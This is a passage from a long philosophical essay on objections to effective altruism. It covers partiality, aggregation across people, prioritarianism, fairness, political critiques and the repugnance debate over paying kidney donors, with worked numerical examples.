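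Pearlman criticises only utilitarian effective altruists who regard doing the most good as a duty, and accepts that someone who gives a tenth of her salary to effective charities can also join a mutual-aid group. A welfarist can also count friendship and solidarity as parts of a good life. Pearlman expects this reply, and answers that nobody could measure such things and that it would be wrong to value them mainly for their results. But something can be good in itself and still be less important than something else. John's sandwich is easy to defend because he is cold and hungry, and that need is serious and urgent. If a neighbour wanted $8 for a better bottle of wine, giving it to him would show just as much solidarity, but hardly anyone would put him before the nine children.

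The point about inequality doesn't apply to mutual aid among poor people. The Black Panthers weren't keeping wealth within a privileged circle when they fed children in Oakland, but a mutual aid network in a rich suburb would be, however much its members cared about each other.

### The order of loves

In late January 2025 JD Vance, the American vice president and a convert to Catholicism, told Fox News that Christians should love their family first, then their neighbour, their community, their fellow citizens, and only after that the rest of the world. Rory Stewart, a former British minister, called this more tribal than Christian. Vance told his critics to look up *ordo amoris*, a Latin phrase for the right order of loves, and asked whether anyone really believed they had the same duties to a stranger thousands of miles away as to their own children.

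Pope Francis answered on 10 February, in a letter to the American bishops about the mass deportations begun under President Trump. He wrote that Christian love is not "a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people. He told the bishops to look for the true order of loves in the parable of the Good Samaritan, and in a love open to everyone. Cardinal Robert Prevost, who succeeded Francis as Pope Leo XIV that May, had already shared an article online that criticised Vance.

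The tradition both men appealed to partly supports each of them. Augustine wrote that we should love all people equally, but that since we can't help everybody, we should look first to those whom time, place or circumstance has brought close to us, as if by lot. That is a reason to start near home, but it is much closer to Jackson's police inspector example than to Vance's view. It favors people close to us because we are better placed to help them, not because they matter more. A bank transfer now lets us help people far away too. Thomas Aquinas gave closeness more weight. He thought we should love our relatives more than strangers and, other things being equal, help them first. But he also held that we should help a stranger in extreme need before our own father, if our father's need is less urgent. When one person is closer and the other needier, he thought no general rule could settle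 the matter and left it to the judgment of a prudent person.

Aquinas therefore gives closeness a finite weight, which great need can outweigh. Vance's question about his children is fair, and almost everybody would answer it as he does. But a ranking doesn't determine how much less the people further down should get, and the dispute was about those at the bottom. One can put one's children first and still think a government should spend a fraction of one per cent of its budget on keeping foreigners alive.

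The parable doesn't refute Vance on every point either. The Samaritan helps a man from a people hostile to his own, but he finds that man lying in the road. The story is a strong objection to putting one's own nation first, but it gives less support to Singer, whose argument would require the Samaritan to help all the wounded travellers on roads he will never see.

### Favouring nearer generations

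Partiality might also apply across generations. Most people care more about their children than their grandchildren, and hardly at all about descendants they will never meet. If this is reasonable, we might give less weight to the wellbeing of future people because they are more distant relatives, without claiming that living later makes anyone less important. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship".

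Suppose our concern halves with every thirty-year generation, falling by about 2.3 per cent a year. With a steady population, the whole future then counts for only about 43 years' worth of people, or 4.3 billion lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.004 lives, about a sixth as many as it would save if spent on bednets.

The calculation works only if the weight keeps falling forever, and Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it shouldn't. Even a stranger counts for something, so the discount has to stop when we reach people who are no closer to us than strangers. If a child has a weight of 20 and the weight halves with each generation, it reaches a stranger's weight of 1 after little more than four generations. Everyone born later has the weight of a stranger, and there may be a hundred trillion of them. To prefer bednets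 to AI safety on the restricted estimate, a donor needs a ratio of 4,000 to 1, far more than a weight of 20 provides. Parfit also thought that partiality does not justify harming people. A government may spend more on its own citizens, but it may not move its nuclear tests to another ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead.

Family ties do not help a donor choose between buying bednets for children in Malawi and helping people in the far future, because neither group is her kin. Partiality gives her a reason to put her own grandchildren ahead of people in the year 3000, but it gives her a reason to put other people's children ahead of them only if living at the same time is itself a relationship that counts.

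Mogensen argues that these limitations largely disappear when humanity decides as a whole, as with climate policy. People alive today are collectively something like parents to the next generation, and are more distantly related to later ones. Together we might then be justified in giving nearer generations more weight, even though no single donor could justify it by her own family ties. That is a respectable reason for discounting the future, but it doesn't settle how steep the discount should be, and the answer to the longtermist depends almost entirely on the steepness.

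Attachment can also make the far future matter more. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that much of what we care about now, from scientific research to the survival of a language, would lose its point if we knew that nobody would come after us. On his view, love gives us reasons to want humanity to continue that don't depend on adding up lives. A parent could accept these reasons without giving any future person the same weight as her daughter.

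## Is adding up benefits fair to individuals and to the worst off?

A parent who multiplies her daughter's interests by 20 or 880 is still adding up gains and losses across people, and so is a longtermist who counts lives in the year 3000. Some critics object to the adding itself. Others accept it but think a total leaves out things that matter, such as who has least to begin with and who made them poor.

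### One person against many

In T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Nobody can free him without taking the station off the air for fifteen minutes, and the World Cup match it is showing has an hour left. His injury won't get any worse if he waits.

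The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped in a television station and will suffer painful electric shocks for an hour unless we interrupt a football broadcast for fifteen minutes to free him. Suppose missing those fifteen minutes is a ten-thousandth as bad for a viewer as the hour of shocks is for Jones. With 100 million viewers, the total harm of interrupting the match is ten thousand times as great as the harm to Jones, so anyone who decides by the total should leave him there. However small the harm to each viewer, a large enough audience would give the same result. Scanlon thinks we must free Jones at once, however many people are watching. He compares Jones with the viewers one at a time, and none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

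Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejects adding up people's losses even when everyone stands to lose the same thing. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need only a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek argues that there is nobody for whom they are worse, since each of the five would lose only his own life, as David would. If all six were strangers to him, he would toss a coin to give each an even chance, even with fifty people on one side. On average, the coin toss would save three of the six, while always helping the five would save five. A donor who agreed with Taurek would have no duty to look for the charity that saves the most people.

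Taurek argues that if the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anybody. He infers that a friend who owned it could give it to David, and that nobody can then have a duty to save the five merely because there are more of them. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, challenged this inference by comparing one stranger's life with another stranger's arm. We might let a man keep his own arm even if a stranger dies as a result. But that permission is a personal prerogative he has because the arm is his, so it doesn't follow that a bystander, who loses nothing either way, may save the arm and let the other person die. Taurek gave the bystander the same permission, but few people would agree.

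One can also justify saving the five over David without adding up their claims. Frances Kamm and Scanlon both suggested setting David's claim against that of one of the five, which leaves four people unmatched. If you tossed a coin anyway, each of the four could complain that you had acted as you would have if she weren't there. This argument works only when the losses are equal, so it doesn't help in choosing between preventing deaths and preventing disabilities.

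### Which claims are close enough to add?

Many critics of adding up benefits want a rule that frees Jones but still lets numbers count when people have similar amounts to lose. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from the common judgments that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but should save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, lets us add up only claims that are close enough in strength to the strongest claim on the other side.

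Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, holds that a person's claim is close enough to the strongest competing claim to count if we could sympathise with her wish to put her own first. Most of us could sympathise with a woman who would rather keep the use of her legs than save a stranger's life, but hardly anyone could with a football fan who wanted Jones to wait.

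GiveWell's rough figures show where this would matter to a charity. Correcting clubfoot in eight children costs about as much as preventing two deaths from malaria, and a lifelong disability is probably close enough to death for the benefits to the eight to be added up and weighed against the two lives. A year of extra consumption may not be close enough, in which case no amount of cash could outweigh a child's life. Many of the Ghanaians and Kenyans in IDinsight's survey gave this answer. GiveWell needs a finite weight, so it had to treat these answers as a measurement problem, but on Voorhoeve's principle they could be right.

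The principle has serious difficulties, though. Suppose you should save a thousand people from losing a leg rather than one from death, a million from a broken wrist rather than a thousand from losing a leg, and a billion from a bad headache rather than a million from a broken wrist. The harms in each comparison are fairly close in severity. But you should also save the one life rather than prevent the billion headaches, so whichever of the four you choose, you should have chosen another. Horton (2021) surveys views of this kind and finds such cycles, as well as cases where the verdict on two options changes when a third becomes available.

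Patrick Tomlin found another problem. Suppose you can either save one person's leg or prevent a thousand broken wrists, and that you should prevent the broken wrists. If one dying person is then added to each side, either choice also saves a life, and the strongest competing claim on each side is now a death. Losing a leg is close enough to dying to count, but breaking a wrist isn't, so you should now save the leg, even though the same thing was added to both sides. A thesis by Van Gils discusses this objection and two others, and proposes matching claims against each other in sequence instead. Adding up all the benefits avoids these problems, but it means not rescuing Jones.

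### Tiny chances of being saved

People accept small risks of death to relieve their own minor pains. Cycling three and a half miles to buy a painkiller carries about a one-in-ten-million risk of death. If ten million people with headaches did this, one of them would probably die, yet none of them seems foolish. This raises the question of why it would be wrong to let one person die to cure ten million headaches. A natural answer is that the cyclists share the risk, whereas in the other case a single person bears all of it.

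The philosopher Johann Frick developed this answer. *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (Heikkinen 2022) gives a simplified version of his example, in which a million children will die unless they all get the same vaccine. Vaccine A protects 99 per cent of them, so 10,000 will die, but nobody can tell which. Vaccine B will kill 10,000 children whom we can already identify by a gene they carry, and protect the rest. The number of deaths is the same, but A seems clearly better because it exposes every child to a 1 per cent risk, while B means certain death for some. Frick concludes that we should judge people's claims *ex ante*, by their prospects before anyone knows how things turn out.

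Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, uses this idea against longtermism. In her example, Arthur can pay for an operation that is almost certain to save ten dying patients, or he can fund AI safety research for a country of 100 million people who face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal catastrophe. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives on average, but each citizen's risk of dying would fall by only one in two million. Each citizen's claim is therefore far weaker than a patient's, so on the partial view Arthur should save the ten, however large the country is. According to a summary on the movement's forum, Curran's argument depends on how little anyone can do for any particular future person, not on treating future lives as less valuable.

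The same reasoning could count against funding bednets. Suppose it costs $10 to protect a child with a net and $5,000 to save a life this way. Then each net lowers one child's risk of death by one in 500. A donor with $50,000 could protect 5,000 children and save ten of them, or pay for an operation on one patient who will certainly die without it. If claims are judged by each person's prospects, the patient's claim is 500 times as strong as any child's, and the ten lives saved by nets may not be counted at all.

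A donor can avoid this result by judging claims *ex post*, by how people will end up, even if nobody yet knows who they are. Some children will almost certainly survive because of the nets, so about ten people have nearly full-strength claims against one. Curran shows that the claims of Arthur's 100 million citizens remain weak, because a catastrophe kills all of them or none. There is a one in two million chance that his money prevents a catastrophe that was going to happen, and otherwise nobody gains anything. So a critic who wants to fund bednets but not AI safety has reason to judge ex post. But then she has no reason to prefer Vaccine A to Vaccine B, since each ends with 10,000 dead children.

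The citizens in Curran's example are also alive today. If Arthur's reasoning is correct, it is an equally strong objection to spending on rare disasters that threaten living people, such as a nuclear power station accident, whenever the money could rescue a few identified patients instead. Some people will accept this, but most governments don't act as if they do, and it is hard to believe that they wrong hospital patients every time they strengthen a dam.

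Frick treats the strongest individual claim as one consideration among several, because if it settled everything, we would have to sacrifice any number of unidentified lives to save one identified person. Heikkinen accepts this, and therefore supposes that AI safety does more expected good than cash transfers but not overwhelmingly more. Longtermists claim far larger differences, estimating that the same money saves between 4,000 and 40 trillion times as many lives through AI safety as through bednets. Frick's view gives a donor a reason to discount these figures, but to resist the larger ones she must also doubt the estimates.

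Heikkinen's objection to the stakes-sensitivity argument concerns how much each person stands to gain or lose, and doesn't depend on probabilities. We accept that someone may lie to stop a murderer from killing ten people, but each of the ten has far more to lose than the person who hears the lie. Few people would think it justified to leave someone to die in order to prevent even an enormous number of broken fingernails. Heikkinen thinks that coming into existence is a benefit, but a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty. If so, preventing extinction gives a great many people a moderate benefit, and the size of the total doesn't show that we must put it first. Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue against views that limit adding up small benefits rather than try to accommodate them, since almost all longtermist projects offer people either small benefits or tiny chances of benefiting.

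### Counting the worst off for more

Someone who is happy to add across people may still object that a plain total ignores who needs help most. A prioritarian keeps the adding but applies it to a curve that flattens out as people become better off:

value = Σ f(uᵢ)

Here uᵢ is person i's wellbeing and f rises more and more slowly, as the square root does, for example. Suppose we can help either A, who is very badly off, or B, who is doing well.

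| | Wellbeing before | Wellbeing after | Gain in wellbeing | Gain in √u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 16 | 24 | 8 | 0.90 |

A utilitarian helps B, who gains almost three times as much as A. A prioritarian using the square root helps A, and would be indifferent only if B could reach 25. Prioritarian weighting is separate from the fact that a dollar adds more to a poor person's wellbeing than to a rich person's. The prioritarian counts that larger gain, then gives it extra weight because the poor person has so little wellbeing.

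In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, Gabriel describes a donor choosing between two programmes for two villages that know nothing of each other. One programme divides the money equally, and the other spends it all on a single village and does slightly more good. If both villages start at 16, and the donor can add 4 units to each or 8.2 to one, a prioritarian prefers to divide the money, but would prefer to concentrate it if that added more than about 8.45. An egalitarian also objects that concentrating the money makes people's lives depend on which village they were born in. But some egalitarians must then see something good in making a better-off village poorer without helping anyone, and a prioritarian doesn't.

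Gabriel's more worrying case concerns the very poorest. Illiterate widows and disabled people in remote areas often have several problems at once, so helping them takes longer and costs more. Literate men in the cities can escape poverty with much less help. Donors who always choose the programme that raises total welfare most will help the men and, over many such choices, neglect the very poorest.

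Prioritarian weights don't necessarily change this. Suppose one programme raises each man from 4 to 9 and another raises each widow from 1 to 4. On the square-root curve, each man and each widow gains 1, although the men gain more wellbeing. If reaching a widow costs even slightly more, the prioritarian helps the men too. A steeper curve would favour the widows, but the theory doesn't determine how steep it should be. Absolute priority for the worst off would also favour the widows, but it would require spending any amount on a tiny improvement for the single worst-off person alive.

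GiveWell's method somewhat favours poorer people, because doubling the consumption of someone living on $250 a year costs half as much as doubling that of someone living on $500. So a charity could spend up to twice as much getting each dollar to the poorer person before the method favoured giving to the person on $500. But this is only because a dollar does more good for a poorer person, and the method gives no extra weight to a benefit because the recipient is worse off.

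Gabriel suggests two changes that effective altruists could make without giving up their methods. They could use equality and priority for the worst off as tie-breakers when estimates are too close to separate, which happens often because the margins of error are wide. Or they could publish versions of their rankings that give extra weight to the worst off, so that donors could use whichever version matched their values. Both changes seem easy to adopt, and a movement that describes itself as open to many moral views seems to have little reason to refuse them. The objection is also limited in scope, because a prioritarian would still send the money abroad. The literate men in Gabriel's example are far poorer than the people who might donate to them.

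Giving priority to the worst off doesn't protect Jones either. On the square-root curve, the combined gains of 81 people who each rise from 16 to 16.1 outweigh A's rise from 1 to 4. Someone who wants to protect both Jones and the widows needs a limit on adding up benefits as well as extra weight for the worst off.

### Fair chances

Suppose two people need the same kidney and would benefit equally. The total benefit is the same whoever gets it, yet most people would think it unfair for the doctor to choose the one with the nicer smile. In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome explains that some of the reasons for giving a person something are claims, which we owe to her, and that fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. We should therefore share out a good if we can divide it, and otherwise a lottery at least gives each person a chance of it.

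Broome imagines a mission so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. One candidate would do the job better than the others, though she is no more likely to survive. Sending her gives the best result but is plausibly unfair to her, because her talent doesn't weaken her claim to stay alive. Broome allows that the result may matter more than the unfairness if the mission is important enough.

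A lottery can give the larger group a better chance than Taurek's coin does. If David and the five each get one ticket, and the drug goes to the side whose ticket is drawn, the five have a five-in-six chance of getting it, and the lottery saves 4.33 lives on average. When there is one person on one side, however many are on the other, this lottery saves on average less than one life fewer than always saving the larger group. Lawlor, in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, similarly argues that numbers matter without always requiring us to save the greater number.

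The case for a lottery is weaker when nobody knows who will be in which group. If each of the six is equally likely to be David, a policy of saving the five gives everyone an 83 per cent chance of survival, compared with 72 per cent for a lottery with one ticket per person and 50 per cent for a coin toss. All six would therefore choose the policy. GiveWell's donors are closer to this situation than to Taurek's, since they rarely know which child will catch malaria.

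Donors do know, however, which kinds of people their money will miss. Gabriel's example is a national HIV plan. Condoms prevent more deaths per dollar than antiretroviral drugs do, so a donor who wants to save the most lives would put the whole budget into condoms and let those already infected die. Most countries have refused to do this. One alternative Gabriel describes gives 10 per cent of the money to treatment. He defends it partly by the value of hope, which a welfarist could count as a benefit. Broome's theory supports it more directly, because it gives sick people a claim to some of the money even if spending it on others would do more good.

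Cost-effectiveness measures put disabled people at a particular disadvantage. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year with a disability as less. Suppose two patients need the last ventilator and each would live another forty years. One is in full health, and the other uses a wheelchair, so each of her years is scored at 0.8. Saving the first patient gives 40 QALYs, and saving the second gives 32. The wheelchair user would lose even if her years were scored at 0.99, whereas a lottery would give her an even chance.

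The scores are also open to dispute, because people who have lived with a disability for years often rate their lives higher than others expect. But the complaint would still apply if her life did contain slightly less wellbeing, because it is the only one she has and she would lose all of it. In 1992 the US federal government rejected Oregon's plan to rank medical treatments for the poor, partly over a similar objection, that the plan might discriminate against disabled people.

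GiveWell's published weights for preventing a death vary with age but not with disability, which is odd if only the sum of benefits matters. GiveWell assigns 127 to saving a young child and 27 to correcting clubfoot. If both numbers measure wellbeing, saving a child whose clubfoot will never be corrected should be worth only about 100. Giving that child the same weight as a child without clubfoot makes sense if both have an equal claim to be saved, which is a reason of fairness.

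Counting everyone's benefits equally can still disadvantage people who are expensive to help. *Effective Justice* (Crisp and Pummer, 2020) repeats an estimate that $40,000 can train one guide dog or pay for more than a thousand operations that reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. Choosing the operations doesn't discriminate against blind people, since the operations help people who would otherwise be blind. But someone whose blindness is incurable comes last because she is expensive to help. A lottery with one ticket each would give her less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being helped, so a donor who wanted to do more for her would need a reason other than her having an equal claim.

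### Who made people poor, and who decides?

So far, the reasons people are poor have made no difference to the argument. Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, argues that they should. Malaria persists where public health systems have failed, and in 2018 the World Health Organization certified that Paraguay had eliminated it, largely through government policy. On this view, bednets treat a symptom, and free nets from abroad may even relieve a government of pressure to provide health care itself. Lechterman adds that good institutions tend to last and benefit many future generations, so effective altruists who believe in expected value should put most of their money into political reform.

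Gabriel's argument about expected value is easy to test with invented odds. He cites an estimate that trade protectionism costs people in the poorest countries about $100 billion a year. Suppose a $10 million campaign has one chance in a hundred of removing 1 per cent of that cost for ten years. The expected gain is $100 million, or ten dollars per dollar spent. That is about ten times as good as handing out cash, assuming the gains reach people as poor as those who get the cash. GiveWell roughly estimates that malaria prevention is about 17 times as good as cash, so the campaign would do better only if its odds were higher, such as two in a hundred. Nobody can tell one chance in a hundred from two, or from one in a thousand, so this calculation doesn't show that effective altruists are making a mistake.

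Lechterman's strongest example is China, where reforms since the early 1980s have lifted some 800 million people out of poverty. But the Chinese government made those reforms, and he also cites the philosopher Mathias Risse's "authenticity thesis", which holds that development has to come from within a country. If Risse is right, foreign donors can neither buy good institutions nor replace them with bednets. Their best political opportunities may be at home, in changing the farm subsidies and patent rules of rich countries.

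Rubenstein's *The Lessons of Effective Altruism* describes a well-intentioned American law that made companies report whether their minerals came from conflict zones in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to activists in both countries, it did little to stop the fighting and made life much worse for miners. Rubenstein argues that effective altruists tend to see individual needs where they should also see power and exploitation. She doesn't conclude that they should simply recommend more campaigns, but she thinks they should pay attention to politics even if outsiders turn out to do best by treating symptoms.

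Part of the neglect came from the movement's preference for randomised trials, which compare people or villages that receive a treatment with others that don't. Researchers can test bed nets this way, but they can't test constitutions. Lechterman worries that the same preference distorts political work. Singer has praised an Oxfam campaign that persuaded Ghana's government to spend more of its oil revenue on small farmers, with an estimated one-year return of 580 per cent. Lechterman replies that Oxfam won because it had spent decades building a reputation and local partnerships, which no donor looking for a measurable return on each campaign would have paid for. Gabriel makes a similar point about the abolitionists, who persisted when their prospects looked poor, whereas effective altruists aim to change causes as the evidence changes.

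The charge that effective altruists neglect politics fits the movement of 2015 much better than today's, because they now do a good deal of policy work. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that came out of one of the movement's training programmes, tests paint in poor countries and helps governments write and enforce limits on lead. Coefficient Giving, the large funder known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has paid for campaigns to loosen housing rules in American cities. By 2026 the movement's critics in Washington were complaining that it had too much influence over artificial intelligence policy.

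That success makes Lechterman's other worry, about power, more pressing. Donors choose what a village gets and can withdraw it when next year's rankings change. He calls this domination, even if the donors never abuse their position, because the villagers depend on the goodwill of people they can't vote out. Moving the money into politics can make this worse. In the United States, a few large foundations spent nearly two decades promoting their own programme of school reform against opponents who couldn't match their spending.

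Lechterman also claims that many people would accept a shorter life in return for freedom from domination. He cites interviews with 60,000 people in fifty countries, who complained more of powerlessness and humiliation than of physical hardship. The interviews show how much these things hurt, but not what people would give up to avoid them. IDinsight did ask poor people about trade-offs, and they put a very high value on saving lives, but the alternative was cash, not political power.

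Crary (2021) makes a harsher accusation in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*. She thinks the movement owes its success less to its moral theory than to its compatibility with the political and economic institutions that cause some of the harms it addresses, and she calls this moral corruption. This plausibly explains why billionaires like effective altruism, but it doesn't show that bed nets fail to save children. Her complaint about animal charities is easier to check. Rating organisations aligned with the movement steer money towards groups they judge effective, and she says others lose funding or change their missions to suit the ratings. If the ratings miss something important, nobody is well placed to correct them, because the groups that object need the same funders.

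Crisp and Pummer propose a sister movement to effective altruism, "Effective Justice", whose members would try to reduce injustice as much as possible with the resources they have. They could do this by acting more justly themselves, stopping others from acting unjustly, reforming institutions, or helping people who are badly off through no fault of their own. Someone with $60,000 to spend on justice in education could pay for a fairly poor American student to attend an elite university, or help Oxfam build schools for hundreds of girls in poor countries. Crisp and Pummer think the schools would do more for justice. They expect the charities that do most against extreme poverty to score well on both welfare and justice.

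They acknowledge that the parallel has limits. Justice may be several different things with no common scale, so a donation could make the distribution of wealth fairer while strengthening an unjust institution, and there might be no answer to whether it promoted justice overall. Injustices also don't always add up. Harming child A by 10 to benefit child B by 20 looks unjust, and so does the reverse, but doing both leaves each child 10 better off.

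Justice also concerns past wrongs, which makes it harder to maximise. Lechterman argues that much of the wealth in rich countries came from colonialism and unfair trade, so handing some of it over is more like repaying a debt than making a gift. A thief who owes $5,000 to a comfortable shopkeeper can't settle the debt by donating the money to a malaria charity, however many lives it saves, and he has no right to tell the shopkeeper how to spend it. Crisp and Pummer can include repayment among the things that justice requires, but they don't say how to weigh it against preventing a larger injustice elsewhere. Berkey (2024) holds that taking global injustice seriously is a further reason to reject definitions of effective altruism that leave out what people ought to do. Lechterman concludes that very little of what the global rich own is unambiguously theirs, but he doesn't estimate how much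 they owe or to whom, so a donor who accepts his argument can't tell whether she owes a tenth of her income or most of it, or which of the world's poor should get the money.

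## What becomes of purity and the sacred?

People who object to adding up benefits can usually point to someone who loses out, such as Jones in the transmitter room or the widow whom no programme reaches. Someone with a purity obligation may be unable to do this, because she can think an act defiling even if everyone involved consents and nobody else ever finds out.

Many Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe God has told them to abstain from blood, and some have died as a result. Secular purity rules are usually less demanding. In 1998 Californians voted by 60 to 40 to ban the sale of horse meat for people to eat. Roth (2007) points out in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* that killing horses stayed legal, and so apparently did selling their meat as pet food. The voters objected to people eating it. Someone with no religion may also object to using a human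 skull as an ashtray, even if the dead person left no relatives who would mind.

### Disgust as a cost

Because an effective altruist's sum counts only wellbeing, it includes the displeasure of people disgusted by eating horse, but not any wrong in the act itself. This gives odd results. If a restaurant serves horse in secret, the 4.6 million Californians who voted for the ban feel nothing, and only the diners' enjoyment counts. If the voters find out, their combined displeasure can outweigh almost anything. The same reasoning applies to gay marriage, which Roth includes among the transactions that repugnance has restricted. Suppose a wedding is worth 1,000 units of wellbeing to a couple, and 4.6 million people each lose a thousandth of a unit from knowing about it. The total loss is 4,600 units, so by this sum the wedding should not go ahead.

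Few utilitarians want that conclusion. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued that someone's offense at another person's opinion is not on a par with that person's own feeling for it, just as a thief's desire to take a purse is not on a par with the owner's desire to keep it. Leaving out feelings of offense protects the couple, but it also gives purity no weight.

The Witness would say that both calculations miss her point. Imagine a pill that stops people from minding blood transfusions. If her objection were only displeasure, the pill would easily solve the problem. She would think it made matters worse, because she would be doing the same wrong without noticing. This reasoning isn't peculiar to religion, since opponents of torture would refuse a similar pill. Unlike her, though, they can explain their refusal by pointing to the victim. A welfarist will ask what has gone wrong if nobody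 is worse off, and she can only answer that something sacred has been violated.

### Paying for kidneys

When such an objection is to paying for kidneys, respecting it results in deaths. About 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney in 2018, for an average of four and a half years. A healthy person can live with one kidney, so more living donors would shorten the waiting list, and paying donors would presumably increase their number. The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 forbids payment in the United States, and in 2019 only Iran allowed it.

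Roth calls a transaction repugnant if some people want to engage in it and others think they shouldn't be allowed to. He argues that economists should treat repugnance as a real constraint on markets, like the limits of technology, because pointing out the gains from trade rarely overcomes it. He also observes that adding money often makes a transaction repugnant. People admire someone who lends to a friend, gives up a child for adoption or donates a kidney, but many recoil when the same person charges for it. Roth helped design exchanges in which two patients, each with a willing but incompatible donor, swap donors. These gained acceptance among transplant doctors, although each donor gives a kidney in return for something of great value.

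Immanuel Kant would have objected to donating a kidney as well as to selling one. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he described giving away or selling a tooth for someone else's mouth as a way of partially murdering oneself. Hardly anyone now takes that view of kidney donation, which makes it hard to say what payment defiles. Modern opponents of kidney sales have to argue that a person may give up an organ for love but not for $50,000, which is a claim about the meaning of money rather than about the body.

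What people find repugnant also changes. Many people once thought it shameful to lend at interest or insure one's life, while buying slaves was legal and open in much of the United States. Some of these changes were plainly improvements, but repugnance alone doesn't show which ones.

### How many transplants would change your mind?

Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, measured how much people's objections to paying kidney donors weaken as more lives are at stake. In late 2017 they surveyed 2,666 Americans who matched the adult population by age, sex, race and education. They randomly assigned each person one of eight payment schemes. The payment was either $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or in a form such as tax credits or tuition vouchers, and came from either a public agency or the patient. Each respondent then chose between the scheme and the existing system five times,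 with the scheme assumed to produce between 19,000 transplants a year, about the current number and half the need, and 38,000, enough for everyone.

| Who pays the donor | Support with no extra transplants | Support if everyone gets a kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Public agency | 64% | 77% |
| Patient | 49% | 63% |
| All schemes | 57% | about 70% |

Support for payment was only about 13 points higher when it would meet the entire need for kidneys, because most people never changed their answer. Some 46 per cent favoured payment even if it produced no extra transplants, and 21 per cent opposed it even if nobody had to wait. Another 18 per cent were opposed at first but switched once the gain was large enough. Of these, nearly 40 per cent switched at the first increase, and 15 per cent switched only when the scheme covered everyone. About 4.5 per cent moved from support to opposition, and the rest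 answered without any pattern.

The switchers behave as though enough extra transplants could outweigh their objection. The 21 per cent treat it more like a side constraint, at least up to 19,000 extra transplants a year, the most the survey offered. But they may not all be defending purity. Only 10.2 per cent always opposed the least unpopular scheme, a $30,000 non-cash payment from a public agency, compared with 29.6 per cent for the most unpopular one. Respondents were randomly assigned to schemes, so it is unlikely that many more than a tenth of Americans would reject every version, and the rest of the 21 per cent objected to something about the arrangement they saw.

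The objection was mainly about fairness. Half the respondents rated their scheme on six moral questions, including whether it exploited donors, was fair to patients and respected human dignity. Making patients pay lowered the ratings for dignity and reduced support by about 15 points, but the main worry was that poorer patients would lose out. The size of the payment made no significant difference to support. The ratings tended to rise and fall together, so a low score for dignity may partly reflect general dislike of the scheme.

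Elias and colleagues also gave the respondents a choice involving real money. They could earn an extra dollar by letting the researchers give a dollar to a foundation that favours more generous compensation for donors. Among those always opposed to payment, 21.4 per cent agreed, compared with 42.9 per cent of everyone else. More than half of the second group also turned the dollar down, so refusing it is a rough measure of principle.

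A welfarist can still weigh opponents' disgust against the benefits of paying for kidneys. Economists put the total benefit of a kidney transplant at over $1 million per recipient, so if payment produced 10,000 extra transplants a year, the annual gain would be at least $10 billion. That is about $180 for each of the 55 million or so American adults who would always be opposed. A welfarist could therefore reject the scheme on grounds of disgust only if these opponents were willing to pay an average of at least $180 a year each to stop it, though they would probably be insulted to be asked for a price.

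### The campaign for donor incentives

Effective altruists have donated kidneys without pay and have also campaigned for donors to be rewarded. Josh Morrison and Thomas Kelly, who had each given a kidney to a stranger, founded the charity Waitlist Zero in 2014 to end the kidney shortage. They argued for donating in *Kidney donation is a reasonable choice for effective altruists*, posted on the movement's forum. Alexander Berger, one of the movement's leading grantmakers, also gave a kidney. A passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Coalition To Modify NOTA*, describes how meeting Berger and other donors made donating feel normal to its writer. The blog's grants programme has since given Elaine Perlman, Waitlist Zero's director, $50,000 and then $94,000 to lobby for donor incentives, according to Scene Wiki's *Elaine Perlman*.

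Perlman (2025), in *One-Minute Ask*, asked effective altruists to write to Congress in support of the End Kidney Deaths Act. The bill would set up a ten-year trial in which anyone who gave a kidney to a stranger would get a refundable tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years. She noted that 447 people gave a kidney to a stranger in 2023, while about 9,000 died on the waiting list. She estimated that each donation saves taxpayers around $500,000, mostly because dialysis is so expensive.

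Some of the money would go to people who would have donated anyway, and paying 447 of them $50,000 each would cost about $22 million. On Perlman's figure, about 50 additional donors a year would save enough to cover that. Elias and colleagues cite a direct saving of only $150,000 to $200,000 per transplant, which raises the number to between 150 and 225. Either number looks small beside the waiting list, though nobody knows how many people the credit would attract or whether payment would discourage others from donating without pay.

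Doctors who oppose the bill worry about safety as well as purity. Gabriel Danovitch, a transplant physician quoted in Noema's *How Much Is Your Kidney Worth?*, fears that people who need the money will hide illnesses that make their kidneys unsafe. A welfarist can weigh that risk, but the objection behind the slogan "donors, not vendors" is harder to weigh. Perlman, McClements and Hausenloy, in *The End Kidney Deaths Act*, answer that everybody else involved in a transplant already gets paid, and that compensation would "honor the gift". They accept that the gift has a special meaning but deny that payment destroys it.

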